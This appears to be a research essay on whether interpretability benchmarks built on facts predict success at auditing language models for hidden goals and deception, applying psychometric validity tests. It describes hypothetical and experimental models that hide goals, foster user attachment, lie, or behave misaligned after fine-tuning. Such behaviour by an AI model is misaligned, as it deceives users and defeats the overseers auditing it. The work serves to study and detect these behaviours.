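DAS is the clearest example of a method that needs material an auditor would lack. Suppose training has given a chatbot the goal of making its users emotionally attached to it. The table lists what the multi-task version of DAS needs for each concept.

| Material | Continent | Wants the user to become attached |
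|---|---|---|
| An input on which to intervene | "Paris is in the continent of" | a user asks whether to see friends tonight or keep chatting |
| An input where the concept has a different value | "Tokyo is a large city" | a similar conversation in which the model lacks the goal |
| The answer expected after the swap | "Asia" | advice to see the friends |
| A question whose answer should stay the same | "People in Paris speak" | a request for comfort, which should still get a warm reply |

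Anyone with an atlas can fill in the continent column for thousands of cities before examining the model. For attachment, an auditor with no suspicions might happen to write the first input while writing a broad set of requests for advice, but they could not knowingly supply the rest.

They could write the second input only if they knew when the model has the goal and when it doesn't. If it always has the goal, no such input exists, and swapping between any two conversations leaves the goal in place. They would also have to know how the goal affects behaviour in order to write the expected answer, since a subtle model might recommend the friends and ask to hear all about them afterwards. Finally, they would need to know which innocent traits, such as kindness, are easy to mistake for the goal in order to choose a question whose answer should stay the same.

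An auditor who already suspects the goal has more options. They could create many pairs of conversations by instructing the model to seek attachment in one version and not in the other. But DAS would then learn a subspace that represents an instructed goal, which may differ from one acquired in training. If the auditor has an earlier version of the model that lacked the goal, they could also compare the two models.

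Running DAS on a list of a hundred suspected goals could also produce false positives. Language models can play many characters, so DAS might well find a subspace that makes a model seek attachment even if the model has no such goal. A successful swap may then show only that the model is capable of the behaviour, whereas a successful swap of continents shows where the model gets an answer that it already gives.

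### Who decides that a reply is deceptive?

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack the examples of deception they need, even though such examples seem easy to produce. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. To label a reply as strategic deception, a researcher has to know what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve.

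A model may give a misleading reply by reflex, without intending to deceive. Smith and colleagues compare this to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, that suggests a habit rather than a plan. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice has probably learned a response to the name. Researchers can test this by changing what they tell the model about its listener and checking whether its behaviour adapts.

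The model may also be playing a role. In one scenario from the honesty benchmark MASK, the model guards a secret facility and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all was well, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. MASK would label the reply dishonest because it contradicts a fact in the prompt, but the model may not have been trying to deceive anyone.

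In other cases, the prompt may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and had great difficulty making it drop that identity. After a MASK prompt, by contrast, telling it to stop role-playing nearly always worked. They conclude that the Qwen prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case its claim to be Qwen was sincere.

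Wrong labels can reverse a ranking. Suppose 30 of 100 replies labelled deceptive are really role-play. A perfect deception detector would flag only the other 70, while a detector that responds to any false statement would flag all 100 and rank higher.

People judge an animal's beliefs partly by assuming it wants food or safety and watching what it does. With a language model, both the beliefs and the aims are uncertain. In a chat, the model also acts only by producing text, so nobody can catch it saying one thing and doing another. Smith and colleagues therefore expect clearer cases from agents that take actions, although those cases also have more possible explanations.

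One proposed solution is to detect lies, defined as statements the model believes to be false, and ignore intent. This solves only part of the problem, because labelling a statement as a lie still requires knowing what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute surveyed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. One model, trained to treat the user as female while denying any knowledge of their gender, assumed the user was male in 23 per cent of new situations.

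They responded by training models that reason in writing before they answer, and kept only replies whose reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also tested the gender belief on new tasks, such as translating a sentence into French, where the grammar reveals the speaker's gender. The new models acted on the intended belief in 60 or 78 per cent of cases, depending on the base model. These labels are better but partly circular, because verifying a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection. Only lies that some method can already detect enter the benchmark. Checking beliefs through written reasoning also favours detectors that read written reasoning.

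Another response is to label behaviour instead of belief. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* reports that participants at the workshop, run by the research organisation FAR.AI, gave their highest rating to a contest in which one team trains a model to carry out a secret deceptive task and another tries to catch it. The first team knows the task, so scoring is fairly simple. Cooney and colleagues accept behavioural labels when a detector is one of several auditing tools. They ask for more than these labels if developers want to claim with high confidence that a model does not believe it has a certain goal.

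### Do goals and deception have directions?

Even with perfect labels, there may be no single thing inside the model for a method to find. In *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, Angelou and Smith (2025) note that researchers have found a direction that reliably makes models refuse requests, but argue that deception need not work the same way. A chess program that searches through possible moves can favour the best one without storing "this move is best" in any variable. In the comments, a reader objected that models seem to store facts such as the capital of France in a simple way, so a detector could compare the stored fact with the model's output. Smith doubted that this would extend to a belief such as "this safeguard is adequate", which is closer to what an auditor needs to know.

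Recent experiments have found directions for several relevant concepts. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks, scored how much it favoured each task, and trained a linear probe to predict the scores. The predictions correlated 0.87 with the scores for new tasks. When they added the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other, the model chose the first task about 99 per cent of the time. Reversing the sign reduced this to about 1 per cent.

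This model thus represents preference linearly, but what the probe measures depends on the character the model is playing. The probe scored harmless tasks above harmful ones for the ordinary assistant and did the opposite when a prompt gave the model an evil persona. An auditor who examined only the assistant would learn little about the evil persona's preferences.

Studies of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly well beyond that task, give similar results. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews earlier work in which misalignment directions from different fine-tuned models had cosine similarities above 0.8 (1 means the same direction) in all but four layers. In that work, removing one such direction cut a model's misaligned replies from 17 to 0.25 per cent. The earlier researchers cautioned that a representation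 with several dimensions could still cause the effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) adds that a direction built by contrasting good and bad replies may also encode their content or style.

How well deception probes transfer depends on which lies researchers compare. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on lies from either role-play or a bluffing game had a mean AUROC of 0.821 when tested on the other kind in a different model family. Ying and colleagues found that probes transferred well among five kinds of truth, including logical and fictional truth, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lying in Llama-3.3-70B. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each of them. A general direction therefore exists, but training on one kind of lie may not find it. This direction may also contribute little to the model's answers, since steering along it slightly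 worsened performance, while steering along narrower directions helped.

A direction for what the model knows may help when a direction for deceptive style fails. Al Zami and colleagues built a knowledge direction by contrasting questions a model could answer with questions nobody could answer. It separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two of four models, and narrowly in a third.

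Researchers have also decoded goals directly. Probes in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) recovered an agent's destination and planned moves, but the task had set that goal openly. In all these experiments, the researchers knew which concept they wanted and could produce examples of it. The results make it more plausible that a hidden goal also has a direction, but they don't show how to find a goal that nobody has named.

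### Is isolating a continent a necessary test?

The best argument for factual benchmarks starts from the shared vector that each layer of a language model reads from and adds to. Information about a continent and information about a goal both pass through this space. If both are directions in it, separating either from its neighbours is the same kind of geometric problem. Continents are the easier case because the answers are known, there are thousands of matched pairs, and the model isn't hiding anything. If a method fails here, there is little reason to expect it to succeed without these advantages. Factual tests are also easy to run and exact, so they can expose a faulty method before anyone relies on it in an audit.

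This is a good argument for using continents as a first test, but a method can be useful without passing it. RAVEL can't test some useful methods at all because they don't use activations. Of the four detectors that Cooney and colleagues tried on models they had trained to lie, the best was one of these, a language model that read the written reasoning, although its lead was partly due to how they had verified the beliefs. Other methods may fail for reasons that matter less in an audit. For example, reconstruction errors can lower an SAE's score, but an auditor may only want to notice that a unit for flattery is active.

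The argument is much stronger for methods said to isolate a concept so that someone can change it. If such a method can't turn "Europe" into "Asia" with thousands of labelled examples, we have little reason to trust it to switch off a goal. The relevant failure is a low Cause score, because an empty feature gets nearly half marks on RAVEL's combined score.

Passing a benchmark on facts isn't enough to show that a method can find goals. DAS has the top score on continents, but it can't search for a goal until someone specifies it. Even then, it might learn a direction that works in one role and fails in another.

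A test can also be necessary without ranking methods in the right order. Suppose methods A, B, C and D finish in that order on continents, and only D fails. Suppose D also comes last at finding goals, as the argument predicts. A, B and C could still finish in any of six orders. Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones, would be between 0.2 and 1, and would average 0.6 across the six. The two rankings could therefore agree fairly well even if the continent scores were useless for choosing among the three methods that passed.

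A benchmark's ranking of methods would carry over to an audit only if the methods differed for the same reasons on both tasks. This is most plausible when the audit resembles the benchmark, for example when a developer has named a behaviour, collected examples of it and wants a direction for monitoring or suppressing it. It is least plausible when the auditor is searching for an unknown goal, because the methods that rank highest on the continent task rely on labels that the auditor doesn't have.

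## How does the multitrait-multimethod test work?

The multitrait-multimethod matrix helps researchers separate agreement that comes from a common skill from agreement that comes from a common scoring procedure.

### Why a single correlation can mislead

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, discuss a study of whether people have a general attitude towards authority. Researchers measured 57 people's attitudes towards their fathers and their bosses, using both an interview and a checklist of descriptive traits. The attitudes towards father and boss correlated 0.64 when both came from the interview, but only 0.08 and 0.19 when one came from the interview and the other from the checklist. The interview and checklist measures of attitude towards the boss correlated −0.10. The checklist was unreliable, which accounts for some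 of the drop, but much of the 0.64 probably came from the interview itself rather than from a general attitude towards authority.

Campbell and Fiske treat every test as a combination of a trait and a "method" of measuring it. Here, "method" corresponds to the scoring procedure, not the interpretability methods being ranked. Two scores can agree because they share a trait or because they share a procedure. To tell which, researchers need to measure at least two traits, each with the same two or more procedures. The matrix is the table of correlations among all the resulting scores.

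Before the multitrait-multimethod test, psychologists often had to rely on common sense. In 1920, E. L. Thorndike noticed that ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated 0.63 with ratings of their voices. He thought this was too high to be real and blamed a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of someone affects every rating. A second way of measuring intelligence and voice quality would have let him test that suspicion.

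### Four kinds of correlation

The matrix contains four kinds of correlation. The values below come from an invented matrix in the 1959 paper, with three traits and three procedures.

| What the two scores share | Psychologists' term | Example |
|---|---|---|
| trait and procedure | reliability | 0.89 |
| trait only | monotrait-heteromethod, or validity value | 0.57 |
| procedure only | heterotrait-monomethod | 0.51 |
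| neither | heterotrait-heteromethod | 0.22 |

Reliability and validity differ by degree in this scheme. Both are agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait, using methods that are as similar as possible for reliability and as different as possible for validity.

Campbell and Fiske set four criteria:

- Scores that share only a trait should correlate clearly above zero, and strongly enough to be worth pursuing.
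- They should correlate more strongly than scores that share neither trait nor procedure.
- They should also correlate more strongly than scores that share only a procedure.
- The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern under every procedure. If skill at finding goals is closer to skill at finding deception than to skill at finding facts, this should be true however researchers score the methods.

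Meeting the first criterion is evidence of convergent validity, and meeting the others is evidence of discriminant validity. In the example, 0.57 only slightly exceeds 0.51, and most of the other scores in the invented matrix fail that comparison. Campbell and Fiske thought this pattern was probably typical of research on individual differences.

The real data they collected were often worse. In one study from the 1930s, schoolchildren rated their classmates on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive. Ratings of different traits correlated 0.63 to 0.78 with one another, but ratings of each trait correlated only 0.10 to 0.16 with a word-association test of the same trait. Another study, from 1936, gave no reason to think that social intelligence was a separate ability. The subtests of a social intelligence test correlated 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but 0.29 to 0.40 with different kinds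 of subtest from a test of general mental alertness.

Some traits did much better. Among 124 trainee clinical psychologists, self-ratings of assertiveness correlated 0.46 with teammates' ratings, and teammates' ratings correlated 0.71 with the assessment staff's. The staff had seen the other ratings, so the 0.46 correlation is better evidence.

Two procedures may disagree about a trait because both are poor, because only one of them measures the trait, or because the trait isn't a single thing. In the last case, better procedures won't make the scores agree. The matrix can't always show which explanation is right. Trochim, in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, compares interpreting a matrix to reading an X-ray. He thinks this reliance on judgement is one reason researchers, who often wanted a single number, have made little use of the test. Another is the work of measuring every trait with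 every procedure.

### Interpretability methods as the subjects

Here the subjects are interpretability methods, and the traits are their abilities to find factual attributes, hidden goals and deception. The table shows how four scoring procedures might measure each ability.

| Scoring procedure | Factual attributes | Hidden goals | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention accuracy | a swap changes "Europe" to "Asia" | a swap removes advice that serves the goal | a swap turns a lie into an honest answer |
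| Classification on held-out data | predict the continent of new cities | recognise new replies that serve the goal | tell new lies from honest replies |
| Steering | an added vector makes the model place Paris in Asia | an added vector strengthens or weakens the goal | an added vector makes the model lie more or less |
| Blind audit | an investigator works out which false fact researchers planted | an investigator works out which goal they planted | an investigator works out what the model is lying about |

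In a blind audit, the investigator uses the method's output without knowing what the researchers planted. Testing three abilities with four procedures gives every method 12 scores. These scores form 66 pairs, and the matrix reports the correlation for each. Of these pairs, 18 share only an ability, 12 share only a procedure and 36 share neither. The matrix also needs 12 reliabilities, which researchers could estimate by repeating each test with new random seeds and new examples.

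The procedures should be as different as possible. Measuring intervention accuracy and steering both involve changing activations and observing the model's output, so a method might do well on both for reasons that wouldn't help an investigator. Agreement between intervention accuracy and a blind audit would be more convincing. Campbell and Fiske consider agreement between two clearly distinct procedures a satisfactory minimum.

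This problem also affects research on language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses a multitrait-multimethod matrix, with 25 language models as subjects, to compare a new questionnaire with the BFI-44, an established personality questionnaire. Both rely on the models' answers about themselves, so agreement between the two could come from the questionnaire format. As the title indicates, the models' self-reports did not match their behaviour well.

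An auditor hopes that interpretability methods that are good at finding facts are also good at finding goals. The best evidence for this would be a correlation between scores that measure different abilities by different procedures, such as facts scored by intervention and goals scored by blind audit, because a shared procedure can't have produced it.

### How a shared procedure creates agreement

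The usual model treats a score as a sum:

score = ability + effect of the scoring procedure + error

The procedure effect is the advantage or disadvantage that an interpretability method has under a given procedure, whatever the concept. For example, DAS may have an advantage under intervention accuracy because it trains on interventions. A procedure that lowers every method's score equally doesn't affect the ranking.

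*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses a more general model for benchmarks of language models, *x* = *Lf* + *e*. Here *x* is the list of benchmark scores, *f* is the list of underlying capabilities, *L* gives the weight of each capability in each score, and *e* is error. The list *f* can also include a scoring procedure.

The table shows how a shared procedure can produce agreement between unrelated abilities. The numbers are invented and include no error, to keep the example simple.

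| Method | Ability with facts | Ability with goals | Advantage under interventions | Score on facts | Score on goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

The two abilities have a correlation of zero, but both benchmarks rank the methods A, B, C, D, so the rank correlation between their scores is 1. Method D is the best at finding goals but comes last on both benchmarks. Someone who saw only the scores would reasonably choose A, which is the worst at finding goals.

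More generally, let *t* be the share of the variation in scores that comes from ability, *p* the share from the procedure, and φ the correlation between the two abilities. If these shares are the same for every score, and the procedure effects are unrelated to one another and to the abilities, the expected correlations are:

- *t* + *p* for repeated scores with the same ability and procedure
- *t* for scores that share only an ability
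- φ*t* + *p* for scores that share only a procedure
- φ*t* for scores that share neither

If the abilities are unrelated, φ is zero, and scores that share a procedure still correlate at *p*.

### A matrix that passes and one that fails

In the first example, ability accounts for 60 per cent of the variation in scores, the procedure for 20 per cent and error for 20 per cent. The ability to find facts and the ability to find goals correlate at 0.3. The formulas then give the matrix below, with reliabilities in brackets.

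| | Facts, intervention | Goals, intervention | Facts, audit | Goals, audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, intervention | (0.80) | | | |
| Goals, intervention | 0.38 | (0.80) | | |
| Facts, audit | 0.60 | 0.18 | (0.80) | |
| Goals, audit | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.38 | (0.80) |

The two measures of skill with facts correlate at 0.60, and so do the two measures of skill with goals. This is higher than the 0.38 for scores that share only a procedure and the 0.18 for scores that share neither an ability nor a procedure. The matrix therefore passes the test, although two abilities are too few to check whether the pattern of correlations among abilities stays the same across procedures.

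In the next matrix, the shares are reversed, with ability accounting for 20 per cent of the variation and the procedure for 60 per cent.

| | Facts, intervention | Goals, intervention | Facts, audit | Goals, audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, intervention | (0.80) | | | |
| Goals, intervention | 0.66 | (0.80) | | |
| Facts, audit | 0.20 | 0.06 | (0.80) | |
| Goals, audit | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.66 | (0.80) |

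The scores are as reliable as before, but the matrix fails because 0.20 is far below 0.66. The factual ranking by intervention correlates only 0.06 with the ranking from blind audits of goals. But a researcher with only intervention scores would see a correlation of 0.66 between facts and goals and might conclude that factual benchmarks predict audit results well.

The abilities themselves correlate 0.3 in both examples. Under this model, a researcher can recover that figure by dividing the correlation between scores that share neither ability nor procedure by the correlation between scores that share only an ability. This gives 0.18 / 0.60 = 0.3 for the first matrix and 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.3 for the second. With real data, a small change in either number in the second calculation would change the answer a lot.

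*Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives simple formulas for dividing the variation in a full matrix. Let *V* be the average correlation between pairs of scores that share only a trait, *M* the average for pairs that share only a procedure, and *N* the average for pairs that share neither. The share common to all the scores is *N*, the share specific to traits is *V* − *N*, and the share specific to procedures is *M* − *N*. In the matrix that fails, these shares are 0.06, 0.14 and 0.60, and the remaining 0.20 is error.

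Marsh and colleagues applied the formulas to data from 18,047 school pupils. They measured five traits, such as academic self-concept and achievement, in each of five school subjects, which took the place of the scoring procedures. About 15 per cent of the variation was common to all the measures, 28 per cent was specific to traits and 24 per cent to subjects. Because they had already corrected for measurement error, they attribute the remaining 33 per cent to specific combinations of pupil, trait and subject. Such combinations could matter in interpretability too. For example, swapping activations might measure skill with facts well but skill with goals badly, and a model that only adds up separate effects would not capture this.

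The common share matters most to an auditor but is the hardest to interpret. Campbell and Fiske discuss a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that used both verbal and pictorial questions. An earlier analysis attributed 61 per cent of the reliable variation to a general factor, about 21 per cent to the form of the question and about 11 per cent to the subject matter. The general factor might have been practical experience that helps with both subjects, or skill with multiple-choice questions, which both forms used. Similarly, interpretability methods might do well on every benchmark because they are good at finding concepts or because researchers spent more time tuning them. To distinguish between such explanations, researchers would need procedures and traits that differ more.

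### Correcting for noise

Random error lowers correlations. If two abilities are closely related but both scores are noisy, the rankings will agree less than the abilities do. The standard correction is

corrected correlation = *r* / √(rel_x × rel_y)

where *r* is the observed correlation and rel_x and rel_y are the reliabilities of the two scores. If the observed correlation is 0.44 and both reliabilities are 0.6, the corrected correlation is 0.44 / √(0.6 × 0.6) = 0.73. What looked like a moderate relationship is then a fairly strong one.

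The correction depends heavily on the reliabilities. If they were 0.4 instead of 0.6, the corrected correlation would be 1.1, but a real correlation can't exceed 1. This can easily happen when researchers estimate reliability from a few methods and random seeds. The formula is also only approximate for rank correlations, because it was designed for ordinary ones.

The correction does not remove procedure effects either. In the matrix that fails, it raises the correlation between facts and goals from 0.66 to 0.66 / 0.80 = 0.83, even though the abilities correlate at only 0.3. The procedure effect repeats from one test to the next, so the formula counts it as part of the true score.

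Unreliable scores can also make good measures seem to disagree. *DocXEval* (2026) compares methods for explaining how models interpret documents, using several measures of faithfulness. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model relied on. When the paper correlated the rankings from these measures, one measure correlated about 0.5 to 0.65 with others. Two had no correlation with the rest, but they were unreliable and couldn't statistically distinguish the explanation methods. Their disagreement therefore doesn't show that they measure something different.

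The correlations also depend on which methods the benchmark includes. If it includes only strong methods with similar scores, the differences between them will be mostly noise and the correlations will be low. Campbell and Fiske warn particularly about samples that are restricted more on one trait than on another. Adding a method that fails at everything can raise all the correlations without helping anyone choose among the good methods.

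### How many methods are enough?

Few benchmarks compare more than about ten interpretability methods, so chance can produce high correlations. For rankings without ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

where *n* is the number of methods and *d* is the difference between a method's positions in the two rankings. With five methods, swapping two neighbours gives Σ*d*² = 2 and ρ = 0.9.

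Five methods can be ranked in 120 orders. If one ranking is fixed and the other is random, every order is equally likely. One order matches the fixed ranking exactly and four differ from it by a single swap of neighbours, so 5 of the 120 orders give a correlation of at least 0.9. Another 5 give −0.9 or lower. The two-sided p-value for 0.9 is therefore 10/120, or 0.083, which is above the usual 5 per cent threshold. Only a perfect match or a complete reversal is significant, with a p-value of 2/120, or 0.017. With four methods, even a perfect match has a p-value of 0.083, so no result could be significant.

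The correlation has to reach about 0.65 with ten methods, but only about 0.27 with 53. A correlation below the threshold doesn't show that two rankings are unrelated. With five methods, the data are compatible with almost any relationship, from none to very strong.

The matrix requires an even larger sample because the test compares correlations with each other. In the matrix that passes, the crucial comparison is between 0.60 and 0.38. A rough calculation that treats these correlations as independent suggests that a difference of that size would need more than 90 methods to reach the 5 per cent threshold. Running the same ten methods on many language models would make each method's average score more precise, but the sample would still be ten methods.

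Psychologists often fit confirmatory factor models instead of comparing correlations by eye. These models estimate how much each trait and each procedure contributes to each score. For three abilities and four procedures, a full model has 45 unknowns: 12 weights for abilities, 12 weights for procedures, 12 error terms, and 9 correlations among the abilities and among the procedures. With only ten interpretability methods, some of the 12 scores would be exact combinations of the others, so the usual fitting technique wouldn't work.

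Larger samples don't always solve the problem. In *Estimation Problems in the Block-Diagonal Model of the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Brannick and Spector fitted the full model to 18 published matrices and had estimation problems with 17. Marsh and colleagues report that the model often fails even on data simulated to fit it. The psychologist David Kenny warns that even a solution that looks good tends to attribute some of the variation in traits to procedures. For a handful of interpretability methods, it is better to report the correlations themselves and how uncertain they are.

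### The test applied to 56 AI benchmarks

The closest precedent ranks language models rather than interpretability methods. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks. Seventeen benchmarks covered four capability concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 covered seven safety concepts, such as bias and refusal. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure and calculated rank correlations between every pair of benchmarks.

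They first removed eight benchmarks. Four no longer separated the best models from average ones. On the other four, scores depended too much on whether a model used the expected answer format. In one of these, bAbI, the instructions were to answer in a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions required two, such as "west north" for a route. Forty-seven models got all 52 of these questions wrong.

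Among the remaining 48, capability benchmarks for the same concept ranked the models fairly consistently, but safety benchmarks often did not. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations between benchmarks were close to zero or negative, so a model that looked less biased than others on one benchmark could easily look more biased on another.

The capability benchmarks had a different problem. Except for summarisation, benchmarks for different concepts often ranked models as similarly as benchmarks for the same concept did. The researchers therefore learned little from a reasoning benchmark that they couldn't learn from a knowledge benchmark. Desai and colleagues also tested whether they could predict a model's answers to individual questions better by assuming it had a separate ability for each of two benchmarks than by assuming one shared ability. Using separate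 abilities raised the AUROC by only 0.011 on average for pairs of reasoning and knowledge benchmarks.

The test did clearly distinguish refusal from over-refusal (declining harmless requests). Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so the two scores were strongly negatively correlated. Treating the two as separate abilities raised the AUROC by 0.062, more than for any other pair of concepts.

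Sharing a scoring format had a larger effect on the correlation between two benchmarks than sharing a concept. For reasoning, comprehension and refusal, the researchers modelled the correlation between each pair of benchmarks using whether they shared a concept and whether they shared a format (multiple choice, free answers checked for an exact match, or free answers graded by a language model). The coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept. For instance, a multiple-choice refusal benchmark clustered with other multiple-choice benchmarks instead of with the refusal benchmarks graded by a language model.

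When they distinguished only between judged and unjudged benchmarks, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058. This more striking result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the data could hardly separate the effect of using a judge from the effect of measuring refusal. All but one of the refusal benchmarks used a judge, and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks did. Measuring every concept with every procedure is meant to avoid this problem, but existing benchmarks weren't designed that way.

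Bias benchmarks provide a cleaner comparison, because several of them cover both racial and gender bias. Desai and colleagues found that gender and race scores from the same benchmark agreed better than gender scores from different benchmarks. If the benchmarks measured two distinct kinds of bias, the reverse should be true. The schoolchildren's ratings showed the same pattern, where ratings of different traits agreed because the same classmates had given them.

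The matrix can also show that a benchmark measures the wrong thing. One question in BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, says only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15.

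Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement among safety benchmarks doesn't show that the benchmarks are badly made, since many safety concepts may have several dimensions. They compare this to the Apgar score for newborn babies, which adds up five signs, such as pulse and muscle tone, that can each be worth checking even if they don't predict one another. Similarly, a method that is good at detecting a tendency to flatter users might be bad at detecting a plan to insert faulty code, so two sound benchmarks for finding hidden goals could rank methods differently.

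They also did not remove the effect of general ability, which probably explains some of the agreement between capability benchmarks. The main patterns were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

### Is "harmful refusal" one thing?

Each score in the matrix is supposed to measure one trait, but a benchmark's average can combine several. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is a single trait. They used HELM Safety, a suite that reports one overall safety score for each model. Four of its datasets seemed to measure harmful refusal, but models passed 92 to 94 per cent of the items on three, which left too little variation to study. They could use only HarmBench, where models passed 67 per cent of the items.

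The researchers analysed 81 models' results on 398 HarmBench items. If harmful refusal were one attribute, a single number for each model, combined with item properties such as difficulty, should predict which items the model passes. They hid a fifth of the results and compared how well different versions of the analysis predicted them, using log-loss, which is lower when the predicted probabilities are better. The best version with one attribute had a log-loss of 0.322. A version with separate attributes for direct requests, requests set in a longer context and requests for copyrighted text scored 0.258. A version with seven attributes, one for each type of harm, scored almost the same, 0.255.

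Copyright was the most distinct skill. Skill with direct requests correlated 0.785 with skill on requests in context but only 0.451 with skill on copyright. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it, while the other items depend on whether it recognises harm and declines. When they removed the copyright items, two attributes still predicted results slightly better than one (log-loss of 0.278 versus 0.293).

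Combining these attributes into one score also affected comparisons between developers. Among OpenAI and Anthropic models with similar overall scores, 13 items showed a statistically significant difference between the two companies. When the researchers matched models separately on each of the three attributes, only one item did. The single score may have created most of the apparent differences, but the separate scores could also have hidden real ones, as Stewart and colleagues acknowledge. Their sample included only 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models, and models from the same company are not independent. Two language models assigned the pass marks, so a different scoring procedure might change the pattern.

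RAVEL's overall score is also an average over attributes as different as a city's continent and a verb's past tense. A researcher building a matrix should therefore record the score for each attribute and each goal before averaging them into one number for "facts" and another for "goals".

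## Are the scores repeatable, and do they track a known right answer?

The first assumption in the inference from continents to hidden goals is that if method A beats method B once, it would do so again. Most of the published evidence on repeatability comes from SAEBench, which covers only one family of methods, sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Chanin examined six of SAEBench's metrics by repeating them on the same SAE, tracking them through training, and comparing them with known answers on artificial data.

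### Five runs on one SAE

Chanin took one SAE from Gemma Scope, a public collection, and ran each metric on it five times with different random seeds. The SAE didn't change, so any difference between runs is measurement noise. The table gives the standard deviation of the five scores, the same figure as a percentage of the mean, and the smallest gap between two SAEs that a researcher should trust after running the metric only once on each.

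| Metric | Mean | Standard deviation | Noise (% of mean) | Smallest reliable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing on 113 datasets, five units | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing on 5 datasets, one unit | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, Cause only | 0.676 | 0.019 | 2.8 | 0.075 |
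| Spurious correlation removal, top 10 units | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, top 50 units | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23 | 0.083 |

The last column is 3.93 times the standard deviation, because the difference between two single runs varies √2 times as much as one run does, and a 95 per cent threshold based on only five runs multiplies this by another 2.78. For targeted probe perturbation, this threshold is almost as large as the mean score, so one SAE would have to score nearly twice as high as another for the two to be distinguishable from a single run of each.

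RAVEL's combined score is one of the most repeatable, partly because its two components, Cause and Iso, offset each other. Across runs, Cause has a standard deviation of 0.019 and Iso 0.018. If they varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013, but the observed figure is 0.001. Runs with a higher Cause must therefore have a lower Iso by almost the same amount, presumably because the mask that picks the units sometimes picks more of them. On Cause alone, which matters more to an auditor, two SAEs need to differ by 0.075 to be told apart.

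### Close variants and training runs

These figures describe one finished SAE. Someone choosing a method also needs to know whether a second SAE trained the same way would get a similar score. Chanin therefore trained two panels of SAEs on activations from Gemma-2-2B and scored them repeatedly during training. The first panel had four different SAEs, one for each combination of two designs and two numbers of active units. The second had four versions of the Matryoshka design that differed in one setting, each trained from three random seeds.

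On the first panel, the metrics' rankings of the four SAEs had an average correlation of +0.44. On the second, the average was +0.08, so one metric's ranking was almost no help in predicting another's. Sparse probing's rankings using one unit and ten units correlated at −0.4. Four SAEs are too few to make any single correlation reliable, but the averages cover many pairs of metrics. Many of those pairs are the same metric at different settings, which should have raised the averages.

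The three seeds also show how much a score depends on the version of the SAE. For RAVEL's combined score, the version accounted for 25 per cent of the variation, the training seed for 26 per cent, and the point in training for the rest. This was one of the better results, as the version accounted for more than 20 per cent in only seven of the 34 scores, a level that pure noise would almost never reach. For Cause alone, the version accounted for 2 per cent, and each seed produced a different winner. RAVEL can therefore give the same SAE nearly the same score every time and still fail to show which way of training SAEs is better.

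The gaps between families of methods in MIB are larger and may well be repeatable, but Chanin's figures can't confirm this because they don't include DAS.

Some scores also fell during training, when one would expect an SAE to improve. RAVEL's combined score and sparse probing rose as expected, but targeted probe perturbation fell for all four SAEs in the first panel with 50 or more units switched off. Spurious correlation removal fell for two of the four even at its standard setting of 10 units, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion training tokens. A researcher relying on that score would conclude that those two SAEs were better before they had finished training.

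### Artificial data with known features

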